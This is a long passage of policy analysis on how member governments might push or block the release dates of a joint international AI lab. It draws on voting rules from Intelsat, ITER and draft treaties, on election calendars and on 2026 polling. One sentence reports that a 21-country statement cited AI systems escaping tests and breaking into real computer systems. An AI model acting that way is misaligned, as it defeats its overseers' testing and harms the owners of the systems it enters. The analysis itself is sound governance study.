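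Chinese officials have also steered companies away from foreign chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Many observers inferred that the government wanted to create demand for chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei. The government probably also wanted to avoid relying on chips that Washington could cut off.

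This policy may have delayed a Chinese release. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed its planned May launch. If the account is right, a policy meant to help China's chipmakers held back one of its AI companies. Like the work-sharing rule for the Symphonie satellite, a member's insistence on its own suppliers could slow a joint lab's release without any vote against it.

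The European Union has delayed rules rather than products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The proposal would move the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce their costs.

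Economic pressure very likely also played a part. In a July 2025 letter, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The letter doesn't show how much they influenced the Commission, which had a real problem with the missing standards. Postponing the rules may let some products reach the market sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to release one. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which include documentation and cooperation with regulators, had already taken effect in August 2025.

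### The call by 21 countries

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They gave safety reasons, including recent cases in which AI systems had escaped tests and broken into real computer systems. They also wanted qualified outside experts to assess the models, and asked UN members to consider a new international body that could set standards, check compliance and convene governments when AI reached agreed levels of capability (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

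The proposal would affect release dates only indirectly. If tests were mandatory, a company could not launch a model until it had completed them. But the requirements Stanciuc describes do not include a minimum testing period or allow the new body to set or postpone a launch date. The statement is also a political appeal, so it binds nobody, including the governments that signed it.

Most of the signatories have no frontier AI company, so mandatory testing is less of a burden for them than for the United States or China. That might have made it easier for them to sign, though nothing suggests that they meant to slow down foreign competitors. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

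The list of signatories also shows that a common release policy might be hard to agree on. Of the nine founders in Forethought's design, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan did not. EFAI's founders were also divided, since France did not sign.

### Companies have their own reasons for choosing a date

Even without government pressure, release dates would not be neutral, because companies delay releases for their own reasons. In June 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model because its researchers had made an unexpected breakthrough (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI delays open-weight model launch to later this summer*). It later put off an "adult mode" for ChatGPT to concentrate on other projects. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press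 (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*).

Companies may also time a launch to please investors. When the government withdrew Fable, Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that a continuing conflict with the administration could have interfered with Anthropic's plans. A company about to sell shares, like a government before an election, has reason to want good news by a fixed date. EFAI's private partners could bring similar pressures into a joint lab.

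It is hard to measure how far a government has moved a release date because outsiders rarely know what the company would otherwise have done. GPT-5.6 is one of the clearest cases, since OpenAI said publicly that it began with a limited preview at the government's request. But in the same announcement, OpenAI also attributed the phased release to its own uncertainty about how people might misuse the model, so the government may not have caused the whole 13-day delay.

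## How can capture be told apart from legitimate political control?

Proof that a government had moved a release date would not show that it had captured the decision, because the lab's founders may have intended governments to have that power. People who design such labs disagree about whether governments should have it. There are good arguments both for letting elected politicians set the date and for taking that power away from them, but taking it away raises concerns about who would set the date instead.

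### The case for political control

Experts cannot determine how much risk a society should accept. In the invented example, testers can estimate how likely an accident is and how fast testing lowers the risk. But they have no special knowledge of how to weigh a serious accident against another month without better medical care, and the date depends heavily on that judgment. The best date is 6.9 months if the members value each month of earlier use at 10 units, 3.5 months if they value it at 20, and 10.4 months if they value it at 5. Two safety experts who agreed about every test result could therefore recommend dates about seven months apart.

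Voters can remove a government that makes this judgment badly, but not a director of testing. Elections are meant to make ministers pay more attention to public opinion as a vote approaches. A government that holds back a system because most of its citizens want it to is doing its job, even if it also hopes to be re-elected. Open political control may also be easier to monitor than hidden influence, which Petropoulos and colleagues feared a neutral-looking board would attract.

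The argument is weaker across borders. A French voter can punish a French minister for a bad decision but not a German minister, so each government answers to only some of the people a joint decision affects.

### The case for delegation

Governments facing an election have reason to give less weight to harm that would come after the vote, when they may be out of office, and to harm to foreigners, who can't vote against them. Countries have independent central banks and drug regulators partly for this reason. Politicians set the aims of these institutions, and officials who don't face voters make the individual decisions.

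Governments might even choose to give up the power to move launch dates. Suppose a lab has ten equal members, and each can once bring a launch forward to month 3 for an electoral gain of 5 units. After subtracting its share of the added risk, a member gains about 3 units from its own early launch, but it loses about 2 units from each of the other nine. If all ten use the power, each ends up about 15 units worse off than if none did. Every member would be better off if all gave up the power in advance, though each would want it back when its own election came.

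Experts have biases too. Testers may wait too long because people blame them for accidents but seldom for benefits that arrive late. Delegation also doesn't keep governments out. Stone found that the United States exerted its influence at the IMF through the managers.

The arguments for political control and for delegation partly concern different decisions. Governments could agree, before a system exists, how much risk they would accept for what kind of benefit, and let experts decide when a system meets that standard. This division seems the most defensible, but it would not end the dispute, because some systems will have abilities that nobody foresaw when the governments wrote the standard, and someone will have to decide whether to make an exception.

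### Who would set the date instead?

If governments give up control of the deployment date, the people who take it over may also have private interests in it. Managers may want credit for a success, contractors may want their next payment, and investors may want income. Under Forethought's proposal, the lab would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Companies could also buy shares in the project, although only countries would vote. The contractor would know the test results first and could influence how long the tests took.

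An investor's interests can differ from the group's as much as a government's can. In the invented example, an investor that received a tenth of the gains from earlier release but bore only a twentieth of the accident losses would want to release at month 3.5.

In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the government of the country where they are based. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Each company would choose when to release its products. The host government could forbid a release, but to speed one up it would need subsidies, lighter rules or informal pressure. Foreign governments could vote their shares and regulate what the companies sold in their own markets.

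Bostrom mainly argues that this model might hold up better than a newly invented institution because it relies on property rights, which courts and investors already understand. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the arrangement. A project owned by the US government would exclude about 96% of the world's population, whereas anyone with enough savings and access to a stock market could buy into a company. Shareholders might also care about more than their dividends, because AGI could change their lives in many ways.

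But influence would depend on wealth, so people in poor countries would have very little, as Bostrom accepts. A shareholder harmed by an accident would still bear only a tiny part of the total harm. If several companies competed, one that held back a risky product might lose the sale to another that didn't. The host government would also remain powerful. Bostrom considers the present system a rough approximation of the model, and under that system an American order took two Anthropic models offline within days of their launch.

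Forethought tentatively prefers its own proposal to regulated private development, partly because a monopoly would allow extra time. But it acknowledges that an international project would be more centralized, which could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. It lists concentration of power among its main doubts.

Private money can also influence the governments that are supposed to regulate. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a campaign network that wants one federal AI law to override state laws. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. By early November 2026, campaign groups on that side had spent $27.9 million on the midterm elections, while groups favoring stronger safeguards had spent $44.4 million. Companies and investors don't always outspend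 their opponents, but even if a lab kept them off its board, its member governments' positions could still reflect their interests.

### Four tests of a disputed date

Whoever has the formal right to decide, members will sometimes have to judge whether a partner's request is legitimate. They could ask four questions:

- Would the date stand if the election were moved?
- Can the member state its reason openly to the others?
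- Do the people who bear the risk have a voice?
- Would the member accept the same rule when a rival used it?

The American deployment of missile defenses in 2004, before tests had shown they worked, was a push. Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops was a block. Each question has a clear answer in at least one of these cases, but none works well in both.

#### Moving the election

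The halt on crops would have happened even if elections had fallen on different dates. It lasted more than five years, during which Denmark, France, Greece and Italy all held national elections, so no single vote can explain it. But that does not make the halt legitimate, because a government that wants to protect an industry, or that fears angry shoppers, may want the same delay in every year of its term.

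The question has no clear answer for missile defense. The planned date fitted both the presidential election and the fiscal year, and nobody can know what date would have been chosen if the 2004 election had been in another month. The test works best when the political calendar actually changes. If a government calls a snap election and its preferred release date suddenly moves too, its partners have good reason to suspect capture.

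#### Stating the reason

The Bush administration could say openly that North Korea might attack before the system was perfected. It could have given this respectable reason just as easily if its real motive had been the election, so passing this test is only weak evidence of legitimate control.

Openness was more useful in the crop dispute, where European authorities gave reasons for waiting that were specific enough for the World Trade Organization's panel to examine and reject. A lab could likewise ask a member that wants a delay to name the test it is waiting for and the result that would satisfy it. That would give the member's partners something to check, which "we need more safety work" does not, and make it harder for the member to ask for another delay later.

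#### Giving a voice to those at risk

Missile defense does fairly well by this standard. Americans would have suffered most if the system had failed in an attack, and they could vote the president out. But they voted in November, a month before a test interceptor failed to leave its silo, and a vote is weak protection if the most informative test comes after it.

Europeans who worried about modified crops had a voice in the EU's Council through their governments. Farmers in North and South America who lost sales did not, so their governments had to complain to the World Trade Organization. Asking who had a voice does not settle whether people harmed by a delay should count the same as people harmed by a release.

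Almost every decision at a joint lab would fail this test, because an accident could hurt people in non-member countries. Forethought concedes that the small group of founders it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. If every possible deployment date fails, the test can't identify the one that a member has captured, though the risk to outsiders is a good reason to give them a hearing.

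#### Accepting the same rule from a rival

The EU did badly on this test. In April 2003, a month before the complaint about crops, it brought a complaint against Australia, whose quarantine rules kept some imports out until officials had assessed the risks. The EU was objecting to a delay somewhat like the one it was imposing. The inconsistency is clear, even though the two disputes were not identical and the complaint came from the EU as a whole rather than the five governments that had declared the halt.

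In the missile case, the United States appeared to accept equal treatment. It had withdrawn in June 2002 from the treaty that limited such defenses, which left Russia equally free to build them, but Russia had much less money to do so. A strong country gives up little by accepting an equal rule if its rivals cannot benefit from it. At a joint lab, the member with most of the data centers might agree that any host country may test a model first, knowing that it would usually be the host.

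This test is probably the most useful of the four for elections, because every democratic member holds them. A government that wants a launch before its own election could be asked to allow one before its least favorite partner's election, on the same evidence.

### Do elections hasten or slow AI?

The budget studies and the missile cases suggest that governments have a reason to show voters something new before an election, but American public opinion in the autumn of 2026 suggests that a new AI system might be a poor choice.

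The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of about three points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

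These answers support political control in that most people want the government to be responsible for keeping AI under control. They also weaken the case for it, because 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted the Democrats to do it better or trusted the Republicans to do it better.

The poll asked about the pace of AI in general, not about any particular release, so someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still welcome a free tutor for their child. A government that shares its rivals' fear of falling behind may also resist public opinion. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, although just over half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

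#### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls AI a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Estimates of how much AI affected people's votes depend heavily on how pollsters asked the question.

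| Poll | What it asked | Share naming AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

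The two NBC results come from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and from Gage. The other two come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which concluded that AI mattered mostly by feeding wider worries about corruption, jobs and bills. The exit poll overstates AI's importance if read alone, since voters could name as many major factors as they liked. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living.

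Politicians behaved as if AI could influence votes. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, and that one advertisement in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction. It is less clear that such advertising helped. According to Reason, Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though that may be because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Campaign groups that backed regulation won nearly everywhere they spent, but the Democratic victory was so large that many of their candidates might have won anyway.

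Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged after the election that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim still expected Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, if the president would sign it. The law would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. It would give American officials clear legal power to delay a release, which the voluntary review created in June did not.

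#### The votes on data centers

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts only one result in the industry's favor, in Harwood, North Dakota, while Reason counts two. Several Ohio towns banned data centers outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power.

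People complained about electricity, water, noise and land in these votes, not about when AI models should be released, and many would presumably have objected to a large factory with the same effects. The votes may still affect release dates, because a lab that can't get enough computing power can't train its next model on time. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

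Opposition to data centers could also affect a joint lab. Forethought would put half of the lab's data centers in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper there. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers have just won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A state that refused to let the lab build or expand could delay a model by months without any member government voting against the model.

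### From push to block

If voters dislike fast AI development, a government facing an election has more reason to delay a system's launch until after the vote. In the invented example, the group would lose about 19 units by holding a system until an election at month 12, almost as much as by launching it at month 3. A member that bears a tenth of the loss would again lose only about 2.

Governments might try to delay releases before an election more often than they push for one. A government can push for a release only if the lab has a nearly finished system in the months before the vote, but it can ask for a delay whenever a release would fall in that period. If the nine founding countries in Forethought's design held elections on unrelated dates, at least one would have an election due within six months about 70% of the time. If each could stop all releases in the six months before its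 own election, the lab could release a system only about 30% of the time.

That is close to a worst case. It assumes that one member can always get its way and that every electorate is cautious, although the polls are American. Few Americans ranked AI as their most important issue, so some governments might decide that a useful new service would win more votes than it lost. Others might delay the public release but immediately let their ministries or armed forces use the system out of voters' sight. In that case, voters' caution would change who got the system first without making anyone safer from it.

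A government that blocks a release when its voters are cautious may be representing them or protecting itself. Asking whether it would take the same position if the election were moved is more useful here than it was for missile defense. A government that wants more testing because its citizens do should be able to name the tests, and should still want them after the election. If it would accept the same model without further tests in the week after polling day, it wanted only to get past the election.

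## Which voting rules make it easier to push or to block?

A higher threshold for approving releases makes it harder for a large member to push one through and easier for a small member to block one. Under a simple majority, members with 51% of the votes can push a release through, and members with 50% can block it. If a release needs two thirds of the votes, pushing it through takes 67% and blocking it takes 34%. Under unanimity, a member with 1% of the votes can block a release alone.

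Raising the threshold makes pushing harder and blocking easier by the same amount, so the choice of threshold depends on which does more harm. In the invented example, a block of more than about 13 months did more damage than releasing with no testing. A high threshold is good protection if blocks are short, or if an accident could be much worse than the example assumes.

### Forethought's nine founders

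In Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the lab's equity and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The lab would sell the remaining 23% in stages to countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote, so the American share of the votes would depend on who buys the 23%.

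| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All but the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| All but the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States can block in every row, because nobody else can reach two thirds without it, but it can push alone only in the last two rows. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%.

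Other governments could change that by buying just over 1 of the 23 points, because American votes fall below two thirds once more than 78 points of equity carry votes. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes, the other governments would need to buy more than 11 points. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that equity held by non-members would carry no votes, but the text is not conclusive.

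The United States has at least 67.5% of the votes before the lab has sold anything, and its share falls as other countries buy in. If it expects to lose its power to push, it has a reason to use that power early.

#### The founders' test

For major decisions such as deployment, Forethought's main text requires approval from at least two thirds of the founding members, as well as two thirds of the votes. Six of the nine founders would have to approve a release, so any four could block it, even though four average founders other than the United States would together hold only 7.5% of the equity.

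The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight in an unfinished draft, but it would determine whether the United States needed anyone else's consent. The same majority could also amend the treaty, so a government with 67.5% of the votes could approve a release alone and then rewrite the voting rule.

One way to measure the effect of the founders' test is to assume that only founders vote and that each decides by coin toss. The American vote then changes the outcome whenever at least five of the other eight founders vote yes, which happens 36% of the time. Any other founder's vote changes it 14% of the time. The United States would have about 28 times the equity of an average fellow founder but less than three times the voting power. This probably understates American power, because close allies of the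 United States would often vote with it.

The test helps the smallest founder most. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If the eight founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%, too little for a seat, but its consent would count as much as Germany's or America's toward the six needed.

#### Decisions that need only a majority

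Under Forethought's treaty, any decision not listed as major needs only a simple majority, which the United States always has. The list includes deployment, but it doesn't cover how long tests should last, when a release comes up for a vote, or whether a particular use counts as deployment. If a simple majority can settle that last question, the United States could declare that giving a model to its own agencies is not deployment and avoid the supermajority that deployment requires.

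A similar difference in thresholds decided the shipping vote of October 2025, when adopting the new rules needed a two-thirds majority but postponing them needed only a simple majority. Whoever drafts a joint lab's treaty would have to decide which threshold applies to a motion to postpone deployment.

### Intelsat's two voting systems

Intelsat's members tried to deal with both kinds of capture, and changed their method after a few years. Under the interim rules of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes but needed partners with another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decision. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, at least some European governments therefore had to agree.

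For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so a united Europe could hold up a launch for two months, after which the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries.

The rule limits the damage a block can do. In the invented example, the group loses about 3.5 units from a two-month delay past the best date, compared with about 19 from a delay until month 12. But the time limit applies even when the objection is a good one. If testers found a serious fault on day 50, a large member could still wait ten days and proceed with fewer partners.

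The permanent rules came into force in 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) based votes on how much each member used the satellites, but no member of the board could cast more than 40%. The other governors, as board members were called, shared any excess equally. The board was to seek unanimity. If that failed, it could approve a substantive decision in either of two ways:

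- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes agreed, or
- all but three of the governors agreed, however few votes they had.

A member with 40% of the votes could neither push a decision through nor block one alone. It needed at least three other members to push, and if it tried to block, the rest of the board could use the other route. Blocking a decision required at least four governors who together held more than a third of the votes.

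With nine governors, Intelsat's "all but three" would mean six, the same number of founders that Forethought requires. But Forethought requires six founders in addition to two thirds of the votes, while Intelsat accepted all but three governors in place of two thirds of the votes. Intelsat's rule would let six small founders release a system over American objections. The United States agreed to this rule for satellites after its allies had been catching up for years. It would probably refuse the rule for AI while it controls most of the world's computing capacity, which may be why Forethought borrowed from Intelsat's early years.

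Basing votes on use would also give a country that adopted the lab's models quickly a larger say over the next release. That country would probably be the most exposed if the release went wrong. But governments would argue over how to measure use. Intelsat's first estimates counted domestic telephone calls of more than 2,000 kilometers, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

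Most decisions under the interim rules were unanimous. Voting thresholds can still matter when nobody votes against a proposal, because members who know they would lose a vote have less reason to insist on one.

### Vetoes at ITER and in MIRI's draft

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, through its nuclear body Euratom, are building it. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), ITER's council needs unanimity to choose the director-general, set the total budget, change how members share the cost or admit a new member. On most other questions, the members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, vote with weights that reflect their contributions.

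The council had to approve the original project plan, including its timetable and milestones, unanimously. Yearly updates need only a weighted vote, so one member can't veto a new date. But it can veto an increase in the total budget, and a new date often costs more. If an AI lab copied this arrangement, a government outvoted on a release might retaliate when the next training run needed money.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization in California, relies much more heavily on vetoes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to the most advanced AI development instead of a joint lab. An executive council would govern the halt. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any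 change. The council would be small partly so that it could act quickly.

The same two countries would control medium-sized training runs, those using between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve a run in writing before it could start. Neither government could push a run through alone, but either could block one indefinitely and for any reason. That rule suits a treaty meant to prevent something, but at a lab meant to produce useful systems, it would let a government delay those systems to protect its own industries.

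| Rule | Who could push | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's draft treaty, if companies buy the 23% | The US alone | The US alone |
| Forethought's main text | The US with at least five other founders | The US alone, or any four founders |
| Intelsat launches, 1964 | The US with another 12.5%, or 8.5% after 60 days | The US alone; a united Europe for 60 days |
| Intelsat, 1973 onward | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | At least four governors with more than a third of the votes |
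| ITER, on matters needing unanimity | All members together | Any member |
| MIRI's draft, on medium-sized training runs | The US and China together | Either of them |

### What happens if nobody wins the vote?

The effect of a voting threshold depends on the default rule, which determines what happens when no side reaches the threshold. A lab could hold back every system unless its members approve a release, or it could release each system on a scheduled date unless its members stop it.

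A two-thirds threshold can make release harder or easier, depending on what the lab does by default. Suppose all the equity in Forethought's design carries votes, giving the United States 52% and the other countries 48%. If the lab holds systems by default and releasing one takes two thirds, the United States needs another 14.7 points. If the lab releases systems by default and stopping one takes two thirds, the other countries cannot stop a release on their own, and the United States can keep any planned date without winning a vote. Even if a simple majority could stop a release, the other countries would still be 2 points short.

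Releasing by default also gives power to whoever sets the release schedule. A lab director who scheduled a launch for April would need no government's approval, only enough friendly governments to prevent a veto. The two-year rule that Nauru invoked at the International Seabed Authority was a weaker version, because it let one government start a countdown that the others had to stop.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the old rule usually stays in place when the council can't agree on a change. A veto therefore protects the default, which isn't always the cautious option. If the head of the treaty's technical body saw an urgent danger, that official could tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could veto the approval, which would loosen the limits again when the 30 days ended.

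Launching a system at a joint lab also changes the default, because a hosted system keeps running until someone decides to withdraw it. Forethought's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not withdrawing one, so withdrawal would apparently need only a simple majority. The United States could therefore withdraw a system alone, while the other members could not do so without its support. If it won backing for a launch before an American election and a fault then appeared, its partners could not outvote it to end the service before polling day.

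A lab worried about pushes would do better to require a supermajority to keep a troubled system running, so that a minority could suspend it. But this rule would also let a minority suspend a good system to protect an industry. A short time limit on each suspension would reduce this problem, provided the same members could not renew it.

### How often is a member close to an election?

If each of n members holds a national election every four years, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one has an election due within the next m months is

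1 − (1 − m/48)^n

For Forethought's nine founders, this comes to about 70% for six months and 92% for a year. With twenty members, the six-month figure would be 93%. These figures assume four-year terms. Australia and New Zealand vote at least every three years and British parliaments can last five, but using those terms raises the nine founders' figures by only one or two percentage points.

An upcoming election matters only if the government facing it has enough votes to act on it. Suppose every government wants to block releases before its own election and at no other time. The table shows how often a block by the nine founders would succeed under different voting rules.

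| Who can block | Elections within six months | Elections within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one founder | 70% | 92% |
| Any four founders | 2% | 17% |
| The US alone, or any four founders | 13% | 34% |

Replacing unanimity with a rule that takes four governments to block would therefore remove nearly all the purely electoral blocks in the six-month case. The rule in Forethought's main text comes close to this, and the blocks that remain are almost all American. The 13% figure counts only presidential elections. If midterms matter as much, the United States is within six months of a relevant election a quarter of the time, and the figure rises to about 26%.

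These calculations assume that governments don't help one another. Four founders with no election coming up could still block on behalf of a fifth in return for similar help later. Elections can also fall close together, and a snap election gives partners little warning.

Pushing requires more support than blocking. Under the main text, a small founder could get an early launch before its own election only if the United States and at least four other founders agreed. The World Bank research suggests that a powerful member might sometimes help a friendly government in this way. If companies bought the 23% and the draft treaty applied, the United States could arrange an early launch for any friendly government, or for itself.

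#### The 2027 elections in EFAI's countries

EFAI calculates that if seven members have four-year election cycles, there is about a 61% chance that at least one is within six months of an election and a 21% chance that at least two are.

Four of the seven states that the Élysée named as founders are due to hold national elections in 2027. France elects a president in April, with a probable runoff two weeks later, and Finland elects a parliament the same month. Poland's parliamentary election is due in October or November, and Italy must hold one by late December. The Netherlands, Germany and Luxembourg have no national parliamentary election due that year. On this schedule, at least one founder will be within six months of a vote for almost the whole of 2027.

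The governments launched EFAI less than five months before the French and Finnish elections, and Telecompaper expects the lab to start work in the quarter when both countries vote. Neither date is evidence of an electoral motive. A launch on a random day would fall within six months of an election in at least one founding country more than half the time, and in two of them about one time in five.

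With the same election calendar, EFAI's voting rules would affect how easily governments facing elections could block a release. If each of the seven states had one vote and decisions had to be unanimous, any of the four governments facing elections could block a release alone. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, five states would have to agree, so three could block. France and Finland would be one vote short of blocking in the spring, as would Poland and Italy in the autumn. If Italy voted early, in the spring, three governments would be close to an election at once, enough to block.

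Such blocks would rarely matter much for a lab that published experimental models. They would matter more if EFAI produced a system that threatened many jobs, because a government would then have reason to fear voters' reaction.

### What votes can't stop

The host of a lab can affect its schedule without winning a vote. ITER has to follow French law on nuclear safety, licensing and environmental protection, and its director-general has to obtain the French permits. Council decisions on these matters also need the agreement of Euratom, the official host. This is sensible because people living near the reactor would suffer first from an accident. However, a host with doubts about the schedule could present them as safety concerns, and the other members could not outvote it.

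The ITER agreement does limit the host in one respect. Other members may leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but the host may not.

Members can also cause delays by delivering what they owe late. ITER's members make much of their contribution in components rather than cash, so a late delivery can hold up the whole machine. Forethought's treaty would also let countries contribute services or products instead of money. A government that had promised chips or electricity could miss a delivery and blame its suppliers, and its partners might never learn whether it had meant to delay the release.

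National export law is a further limit. The ITER agreement does not require members to transfer equipment or technology in breach of their own export controls. If an AI lab's treaty had a similar clause, an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would not break the treaty. Half of the computers in Forethought's design would be in the United States, where such an order would have the greatest effect.

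Forethought's shutdown switches would give the smaller founders some physical power. The proposal does not specify whether one government could use a switch without the others' consent. If it could, every founder would have a veto over running any model at all, and the thresholds for deployment would matter much less. If consent were required, the switches would offer little protection to a single government that had lost a vote.

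Most of these powers are better suited to blocking deployment than to pushing for it. A host can cut off electricity, refuse a permit or bar foreign users, but it can't use them to make a model safe sooner or to win its partners' consent. It would need all the model's weights to release a system alone, which is why Forethought wants to divide control of them. The main exception is informal influence of the kind Stone found at the IMF, which a government could use to persuade the lab's staff to finish their tests early, before any government votes.

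## What could hold governments to an agreed process?

Voting rules can't stop a government from pressuring the lab's staff or cutting off its electricity, so the founders would need other safeguards too. They could settle the procedure before anyone knows whose election is coming, reduce what a member gains by moving a date, or make it physically hard for one member to act alone. Governments have tried most of the procedural safeguards in other fields, but the physical ones are still mainly proposals.

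### Release criteria agreed in advance

Before a system exists, members could agree on which tests it must pass and how long the tests must run. No government would know whether it would want that system early or late, so each would have reason to choose criteria it could accept either way. Agreeing early would mainly weaken the electoral motive. It would also make blocking harder, because a member that wanted more time would have to explain why the agreed tests weren't enough.

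The American approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 is a good test of this idea. That summer, while vaccine makers were still designing their final trials, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, told them it would want about two months of safety data after participants' last dose. Stephen Hahn, who led the FDA, later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led committee of the House of Representatives, that the agency chose two months because of when side effects usually appear.

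By September it was clear that this requirement would push any approval past the presidential election on 3 November. President Trump wanted a vaccine before then, and the White House held back the FDA's written guidance for weeks. On 6 October the FDA put the two-month requirement into briefing papers for its outside advisers without asking permission. The White House approved the guidance the same day. Pfizer applied for emergency approval on 20 November and received it on 11 December.

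The criteria probably survived because the FDA had shared them early. WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House*, an Associated Press report, notes that the holdup may have had little practical effect because every developer already knew what the agency wanted. The companies also had reasons to comply. Nine had publicly promised to wait for evidence from a large trial, and they needed the FDA's endorsement to persuade people that their vaccines were safe.

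Criteria set in advance protected the vaccine trials better than they protected the FDA's review afterward. On 11 December 2020, Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, reportedly told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to resign if the agency did not approve the vaccine that day. The agency had already decided the evening before to approve it, so the threat can't have gained much time. But a lab director might face the same threat a month before the tests were finished.

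The two-month rule also had a drawback. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States did, at a time when thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day or two. A government that wants to relax a lab's criteria may have an equally good argument against delay.

AI developers also know less about what to test for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a US government project set risk thresholds at which work must stop, and require a safety case (a reasoned argument backed by evidence) before each new stage. But it found that companies' existing thresholds were often vague. Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would trigger its next level of precautions, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would matter. A government could exploit such gaps by arguing that a doubtful result was a pass.

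Member governments could also change the criteria. Forethought proposes setting the lab's scaling policy, which specifies the precautions for more capable models, by supermajority vote. The same supermajority could presumably relax it. The founders could make this less tempting by requiring that any change apply only to the next system, not to one already in testing.

### A fixed calendar

Ministers often have reason to want bad economic figures published after an election. Statistics agencies deal with this by announcing publication dates before anyone knows what the figures will show. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Short guide to Code of Practice Standard three* sets out the British rules. Agencies publish a calendar for the next 12 months, give an exact date four weeks ahead where possible, and normally publish at 9.30 in the morning. To change an announced date, they need their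 chief statistician's agreement and must promptly explain why.

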